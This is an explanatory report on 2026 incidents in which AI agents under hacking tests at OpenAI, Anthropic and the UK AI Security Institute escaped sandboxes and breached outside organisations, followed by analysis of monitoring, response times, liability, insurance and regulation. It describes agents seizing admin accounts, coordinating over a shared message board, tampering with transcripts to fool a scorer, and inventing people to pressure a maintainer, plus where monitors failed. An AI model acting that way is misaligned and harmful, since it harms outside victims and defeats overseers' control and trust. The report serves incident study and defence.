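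On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff wrongly advised that there was no need to stop the run, even though detection had worked and the diagnosis was largely right. One likely reason is that hacking is expected in a hacking test, so a network scan can look normal unless the responder knows exactly which systems the agents are allowed to attack.

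By then, agents had given themselves administrator rights over the package service. On 4 July, their traffic overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, found an unauthorised administrator account, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

According to the report, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at this point that the message board existed, or understand what the agents' communication meant. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but that information had not reached the leaders, who needed it to judge whether a restart was safe.

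Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI had closed the route the agents had been using, but they still had the same tasks and reasons to look for another. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. This was weak evidence of a repair, since three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. An agent reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild.

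A better test would have been to let a few closely watched agents attack the rebuilt service before the full run. Independent investigators later found that the new experiments launched tens of thousands of agents.

### Eleven days until the next alert

Agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July and ran their own commands on its servers that afternoon. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were behind the attack.

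The alert that led OpenAI to the answer came on 19 July and concerned something else. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual requests from accounts linked to the package service |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
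| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine that runs the package service |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete the administrator account |

If responders had paused the runs within two and a half hours of the alert, they would probably have prevented everything between the first and last rows. OpenAI does not break down how responders spent the five and a half hours. The delay is hard to excuse because the same test had caused a security incident two weeks earlier.

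A failure that nobody notices can make the next one easier. The agents that broke in on 19 July ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but they regained administrator access with a key and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI made its involvement public the next day. The cleanup took longer, as responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version. Most playbooks begin with an up-to-date list of running systems, which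 would have made the shutdown quicker.

### Safeguards left out of the tests

OpenAI's products have several protections that the test agents lacked. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, system prompts include instructions to stay within bounds, and an "auto-review" model checks actions that need extra permissions. OpenAI turned off the classifiers to see what the models could do without them. This is reasonable in a hacking test, which the classifiers would otherwise block. But without these protections, containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox, and nobody had added a monitor designed to detect agents leaving it.

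OpenAI had a monitor that reads models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. It had mostly used this monitor on employees' everyday use of coding agents, and much less on research runs, where the most capable models worked with the fewest restrictions.

After the incident, OpenAI tested what its safeguards would have done:

- The chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
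- Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- In a repeat of the test, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level.

These results are a strong reason to extend product safeguards to internal work, but they are preliminary, and OpenAI does not report how many false alarms the monitors would have raised in the same weeks. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and after each one the agents kept running or soon started again.

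Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers and outside experts have warned that the company's newer model, Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI's revised plan covers both alerting staff and deciding whether to stop the activity. The company is extending its chain-of-thought monitor to training and testing, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

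Severity triggers in OpenAI's plan will define which behaviour requires escalation, such as attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security. The plan will also clarify who can make decisions such as pausing or ending activity, isolating systems, notifying the organisations affected and approving a restart. OpenAI is still developing parts of this, including the triggers and the tools for stopping every test of a given type at once.

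The most important change is that the new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July and staff had used the full hour, the pause would have come at about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets.

The rule would have worked on 27 June only if OpenAI had defined a false alarm carefully. Responders that day confirmed the scan was real, traced it to a known test and let it continue. A responder could do the same under the new rule by treating an explained alert as a false alarm. The trigger for unauthorised coordination should prevent this, as long as it applies even when everyone knows which test caused the alert.

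Frequent false alarms could also weaken the rule. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments, and a team that has to pause expensive experiments every night will be tempted to do the same. Planting violations would show how often responders mistake real ones for false alarms.

### What the independent investigators found

OpenAI invited an outside investigation by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three researchers learned during six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment and examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board.

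Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After one agent showed on 11 July that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, participation rose within hours from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%.

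When agents share a service and can read each other's notes, an alert about one misbehaving agent can mean that hundreds more are about to misbehave. Stopping only that agent would achieve little, because the others could continue from its notes. Responders need to be able to stop every agent that shares the service and shut down the channel between them.

The attack also seems to have slowed partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an unrelated process ended them. OpenAI had not noticed the attack, and Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the next day.

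Some agents tampered with the records that responders rely on. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent made one command appear in place of another. The cases investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. An organisation should therefore record network traffic and tool use outside the agent's environment, where the agent cannot change the record.

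The investigation was limited because the researchers could not question the main model and depended on data that OpenAI supplied. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they acknowledge that it made mistakes and could have misled them. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned changes. The findings are good independent evidence of what the agents did, but the account of why OpenAI's staff were slow comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

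### Anthropic's search through old test runs

Anthropic found incidents involving Claude because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations in total. An outside partner, Irregular, ran the test environment. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

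| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement in the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review, finds signs of internet access and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Reviewers identify all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
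| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |

The response was fast once the review began, but the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked properly that the environment was sealed, and nobody was watching these runs as they happened. Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, which is a poor way to find something this rare. Reviewers reading a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

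Anthropic made its discovery on a Friday and notified the organisations three days later, on the Monday. That was also a long time to wait, because in two of the incidents Claude had taken credentials that may still have worked over the weekend. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

While preparing transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that the first review had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, concludes that an audit's coverage limits its credibility. An organisation that announces a clean result should say which logs it searched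 and which it no longer has.

Anthropic's September report also tests whether two existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The monitors were Claude Code's auto mode and an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed the incident; it flagged about 1% of actions |
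| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it; it flagged about half of the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, but probably only because the model described the harm |

In the first case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The internal research model presented the opposite problem, because its actions alone revealed little and the monitor needed its reasoning to recognise the harm. A sensible response is to run two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and to investigate if either raises an alarm. OpenAI's plan relies heavily on reading reasoning, so it is vulnerable to the first problem unless another monitor judges the actions separately.

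Anthropic has since built a classifier that watches tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, these live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Stopping the task before alerting someone suits fast failures better than OpenAI's order does, because no harm builds up while that person decides what to do.

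Google had a similar case, also in tests run by Irregular. According to Raftari, Google's model Gemini entered the systems of three organisations in May, but the public learned of this only in September. Google said that the model stopped each time and that the organisations had been told. It reportedly made no announcement at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage.

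### The UK institute's hour

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) contained its own incident within an hour of the first alert. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the agents had internet access by design. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

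On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, declared an incident, stopped all related tests and isolated the machines. Staff did not yet understand what had happened, but they had the authority to stop everything anyway.

However, the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. The institute had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Its general security tools detected the agent because it used Tor, which is unusual. An agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have continued longer. The institute also admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

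### How serious the incidents were

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, rates such events on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental loss of control). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at level 2. The incidents met that level because the agents' behaviour had spread from test environments to live systems, and because several pieces of evidence all pointed to agents acquiring unauthorised access.

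IST identifies three conditions that the incidents shared: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. IST considers the AISI case the most worrying because the agent also deceived people.

Level 2 seems a fair description of what was known when IST published its analysis on 6 August, before OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's fourth incident. But a responder needs to know how fast the harm is growing, and the scale measures only how much control has been lost. An agent that has just found one working password might rate low on such a scale and still need to be stopped immediately. IST's 2025 exercises, which rehearsed a loss of control at an AI laboratory, had already suggested that monitoring and response were lagging behind what models could do.

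### Whether ordinary companies should worry

A retailer's refund agent is very unlikely to repeat the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents were told to hack and had few safeguards and, in some cases, enough computing power to run for days. Many also had tasks that may have been impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

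Agents also push past obstacles in ordinary work. OpenAI first saw this in a spreadsheet task with missing files, a problem any office could have. Anthropic tested its models on simulated software and data engineering tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. The newer models did much better, but a company may still be using an older one. The PocketOS agent was doing routine maintenance with an ordinary commercial product when it deleted a live database after a credential failed.

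The mistakes in the response are more likely to recur at other organisations than the attacks are. Somebody saw a warning and did not pass it on. Responders repaired the fault that had caused an outage and restarted the system without asking why agents were there. Monitoring covered the products but not the internal experiments. These mistakes don't require an advanced model, and a company with one engineer on call at night is at least as likely to make them as OpenAI is.

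Ordinary companies are also less equipped to investigate failures. Anthropic could search for incidents from January because it had kept the transcripts. A company that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days could not have found any of the four incidents. It might never learn of a similar failure unless a victim got in touch, and the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it uses AI in its defences, which probably made detection easier.

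The cases therefore provide little evidence of how often a company's agents will fail, but a good deal of evidence of how a company is likely to respond when one does. They come from organisations that chose to publish or that journalists exposed. A laboratory that caught an escaping agent in its first minute would have had little to report, so the published cases probably make responses look slower than they usually are.

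### How fast is fast enough

A response is adequate if it ends before the serious harm begins:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until serious harm

| Case | From first unauthorised access to an alert or discovery | From then until the tests began to stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | 11½ days | 5½ hours |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Up to about 3 months | Same day |
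| AISI | Up to 3 days | Under 1 hour |

In every case, noticing the failure took far longer than stopping it. The OpenAI row starts on 8 July, when agents regained internet access, and leaves out the earlier warnings. Agents first extracted Hugging Face's data about 76 hours later. If an alert had come when they regained access, even a response the next day would have prevented the breach.

Other harm came much sooner. On 19 July, agents read OpenAI's secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious software package that was public for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it. OpenAI's new targets allow 30 minutes to notify staff and 30 more to decide. That is fast enough for the 19 July incident but could be too slow for the software package, and it would be too slow for a case like PocketOS, which lost its database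 in nine seconds.

These cases suggest different limits for different kinds of failure:

| What the agent is doing | Adequate response |
|---|---|
| Attempting something irreversible, such as deleting live data or publishing code | An automatic block before the action |
| Using a system or credential outside its task | An automatic pause within a minute, and a person investigating within 30 minutes at any hour |
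| Causing losses that the organisation can afford or reverse | A stop before losses reach a limit set in advance |
| Possibly exposing another organisation's data or credentials | A warning to that organisation the same day, even if the facts are incomplete |

The 30-minute limit is a judgement based on a few incidents, and a small company may need to pay an outside service to meet it at night. An automatic pause makes a slower human response much less dangerous if the agent can stop safely partway through its task.

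For affordable losses, the organisation can calculate the limit:

minutes allowed = largest acceptable loss ÷ loss per minute

The retailer's faulty agent was losing $90 a minute. If the retailer would accept a loss of $5,000, it would have about 55 minutes from the first wrong refund to stop the agent. Stopping it actually took 160 minutes, including 140 before the alert. Even if the engineer had suspended the refund tool the instant the alert arrived, the agent would have paid out $12,600, so a faster response by staff could not have kept the loss within the limit. An alert after ten wrong refunds, about five minutes into the failure, would have left them 50 minutes to act.

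A drill should therefore measure time from the agent's first wrong action. Drills can easily start timing at the alert instead, but OpenAI's eleven and a half days would then count as five and a half hours.

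## Who answers when an agent causes harm

The wrong refunds cost the retailer $10,350 in one night. Its managers will want to know who inside the company was responsible for the agent, whether the model's supplier was at fault, and who should pay. These questions can have different answers. For example, a manager may be responsible for an agent whose fault came from the supplier, while the contract leaves the whole loss with the retailer.

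### Naming an owner

IMDA divides responsibility inside a company among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and limit the data agents may access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and regularly look for weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the rules and report faults.

One of IMDA's case studies shows this division. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, uses three agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system meets a real business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on access rights, tools and data sources. The development team, called the AI Factory, builds and maintains the system. Users and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

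The AI Factory also monitors changes to the underlying model and manages updates, so users don't have to work out why the drafts have changed. The retailer needed a similar rule on the night it switched models. But PwC's system is an easy case, because a bad draft does little harm until somebody uses it, whereas a refund agent pays customers before anybody reviews the refund. The agent's owner therefore also needs the power to stop it, reject a new model and get money for testing.

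The retailer should probably make its head of customer service the agent's owner, because that department sets the returns policy and benefits from the agent. An engineer would understand the software better but wouldn't have the authority to decide whether the savings justify the risk. The company should also appoint a deputy, list both people by name rather than just job title, and update the names when people leave, so that staff know whom to call at night.

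Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent's work crosses departments. If a customer service agent asks a finance agent to pay a refund, each department can reasonably say that the other's agent made the decision. IMDA notes that companies usually tie responsibilities to fixed workflows, whereas agents choose some of their steps as they work. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) adds the problem of unsanctioned AI. If an employee starts using an agent without telling anyone, neither the security team nor any business unit owns the risk.

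Naming an owner for each agent would not be enough for many companies. Most organisations in the vendor-sponsored surveys that Stojan cites could not reliably tell agents from people in their logs, so they might not know whose agent had caused a particular loss even if every agent had a named owner.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. The term compares the human operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

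The person overseeing an agent and the company deploying it can share the blame for harm, as a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was partly at fault, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

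An approval checkpoint can put a reviewer in the same position. To hold her fairly responsible for a decision, the organisation has to give her:

- **Authority:** she can refuse an action or stop the agent without asking anyone, and nobody punishes her for a delay that turns out to be unnecessary.
- **Information:** she can see the facts that would reveal a mistake, and not only the agent's description of them.
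- **Time:** she has long enough to check those facts.

Suppose a manager tells one of the retailer's reviewers to clear twice as many requests as she can properly check, and she approves a wrong $900 refund. The manager is more responsible than she is. The AI Act's list of what deployers must give overseers doesn't expressly mention time.

An organisation can check whether it is blaming the right person by giving the same request to other trained reviewers under the same conditions. If most of them also approve it, punishing one reviewer will not prevent the next mistake. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to refuse a planted dangerous command. A failure that common is a fault in the review process, even if some of the testers were careless.

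### Dividing duties between companies

A deployer may buy its model from one company, its agent software from another and its computing from a third. When such a system fails, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026), the model company blames the product's configuration, the product company blames the customer's deployment, and the customer blames undocumented changes by whoever installed it.

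CoSAI tries to settle these arguments in advance. Its framework divides an AI system into five layers: the business use, the information, the application, the platform and the model. Every component within each layer should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI's example is a customer service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The same division works for the retailer's refunds, as the right-hand column shows.

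| Party | Accountable for in CoSAI's example | Equivalent for the wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting known weaknesses | Warning customers of known problems with the new version |
| Platform provider | Isolating customers' systems from each other | Keeping the service and its records intact |
| Application developer | Input checks, guardrails and limits on data access | Making the refund tool check whether an item was a final sale |
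| Deployer | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and planning for incidents | Testing the new version before using it, and setting an earlier alert |

Under this scheme, responders ask which controls failed and who must repair them, which is more useful during an incident than asking whose fault it was. The scheme works less well for deciding who pays, because all four parties may have failed at once and it gives no way to divide the loss between them. Responsibilities can also overlap. CoSAI gives agent platforms primary responsibility for safety controls on tools and application developers a supporting one, so the two could still argue over who should have added a missing check.

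The framework is voluntary, so a deployer has to write these duties into its contracts. IMDA recommends contracts that cover security, performance guarantees and data protection. If a supplier won't provide logs of tool calls or a separate identity for each agent, IMDA suggests looking for another product or giving the agent less sensitive work. A small company can rarely change a large supplier's terms, but it can decide not to connect the agent to its customer database.

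Contracts do little to help outsiders harmed by an agent. The 15 systems that installed Claude's malicious package during a test need not have had any connection with Anthropic or its testing contractor. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused such an incident may also hold the main evidence, and may not look at it until something else prompts a search. It advises companies to check whether their suppliers must tell them about incidents that spread from the suppliers' systems to their own. A contract can require this of a supplier, but not of a laboratory the company has never dealt with.

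### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

Anthropic's incidents happened in tests run by its outside partner, Irregular. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that Meta had a similar incident, in which one of its models broke into a real company during a test. Meta said Irregular had mistakenly allowed the model to access the internet. Irregular says it has fixed the problems and is writing new standards for such tests.

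Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will help to work out whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.
- Have the model examine the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
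- Confirm that each task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for a way around it.
- State the permitted targets and actions in every prompt. Limits should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not claims that access does not exist.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

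The advice about wording responds to the incidents. Anthropic thinks falsely telling Claude it had no internet access may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied despite the configuration mistake.

These practices give testers most of the daily work, but Anthropic should still check that they do it. It chose the testers and gave them models without the usual safeguards, and it admits that its own security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Its announcement doesn't mention a penalty for breaking the commitment. A stronger arrangement would let Anthropic cut off a tester's access to the model until the tester had proved that the sandbox was sealed.

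### What courts have decided

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. According to CoSAI, Air Canada had to pay Moffatt $812.02.

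The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The need for reasonable reliance limits where the decision applies. CoSAI also describes a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and he would have struggled to convince the same tribunal that he believed the offer. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned what a chatbot told a customer, not an action that an agent took.

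*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a supplier can be held liable for decisions made with its software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform without success. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning legally that it acted on their behalf. The employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the task of rejecting applicants, which people used to do.

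In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated, which Workday denies. If Mobley's theory succeeds, a supplier whose software makes decisions for its customers will find it harder to argue that only the customers are responsible. A company that only sells a general-purpose model is less directly involved in those decisions and would be harder to sue on this theory.

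Since January 2026, California law has also prevented companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, relies on this law in a lawsuit it filed in late September. The non-profit alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law through its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

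OpenAI is not automatically liable. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access, but OpenAI did not realise for days that its agents were there. The non-profit's best argument is probably that OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. A court will have to decide whether OpenAI must have known about this particular intrusion or only that its agents were misbehaving.

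### What changes in European product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Anyone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

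Several of the rules suit AI systems, which change after sale and are hard for outsiders to examine:

- The manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise from its later updates, or from a failure to supply security updates.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer itself.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if it doesn't.
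- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. A family could claim if a defective agent wiped its photo collection, but PocketOS could not claim for its deleted database, nor the retailer for its wrong refunds. The directive also excludes discrimination and purely financial losses. It therefore makes manufacturers more accountable to consumers, but liability for most losses from business agents will still depend on contracts and national law. The Commission had also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but dropped it in 2025.

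### What insurers will cover

Many business insurance policies predate AI agents and don't mention them, which leaves insurers and policyholders unsure whether the policies cover an agent's mistakes. Some insurers are now removing the doubt by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some kinds of professional and management liability cover. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected.

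Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the companies use one model and fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but only the second could ruin the insurer.

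The retailer might not recover its loss even without an AI exclusion. A general liability policy covers certain kinds of harm to others, but the retailer mostly lost its own money. A cyber policy may require a security breach, and the refund agent used valid credentials to do its normal job. The retailer might have an easier claim for the misdirected emails if the policy covers accidental disclosure. A deployer should describe a few specific failures to its insurer and get written answers on which ones the policy covers.

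### How American authorities responded

Fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026 to warn that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI.

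Members of Congress mostly asked the companies for answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify, and that Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to both companies about their security. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to request a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also called for mandatory independent audits, which his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require.

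The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. According to an anonymous source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Marketing is relevant because a company can break consumer protection law by promising more safety than it delivers.

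California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the suit as an effort to force the company to change its business practices. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". Other laboratories also had incidents, but that is a stronger reason to investigate them than to leave OpenAI alone.

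American authorities are relying largely on consumer protection and computer crime laws, which legislators did not write for escaped agents. These laws let officials act quickly, but they don't specify what a careful laboratory should have done. A detailed court order could begin to set that standard.

### Whether the EU can act on failures during testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office can demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market.

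OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

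The dispute is over the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both sides from a Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped a test. An unnamed Commission official replies that the Commission won't police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to the article, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

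The comparison is a better argument that such a rule should exist than that the Act contains one. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines this as planned testing of a system for its intended purpose, which an accidental escape does not fit well. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, a 2025 paper, had already argued that the Act often does not account for how AI research works.

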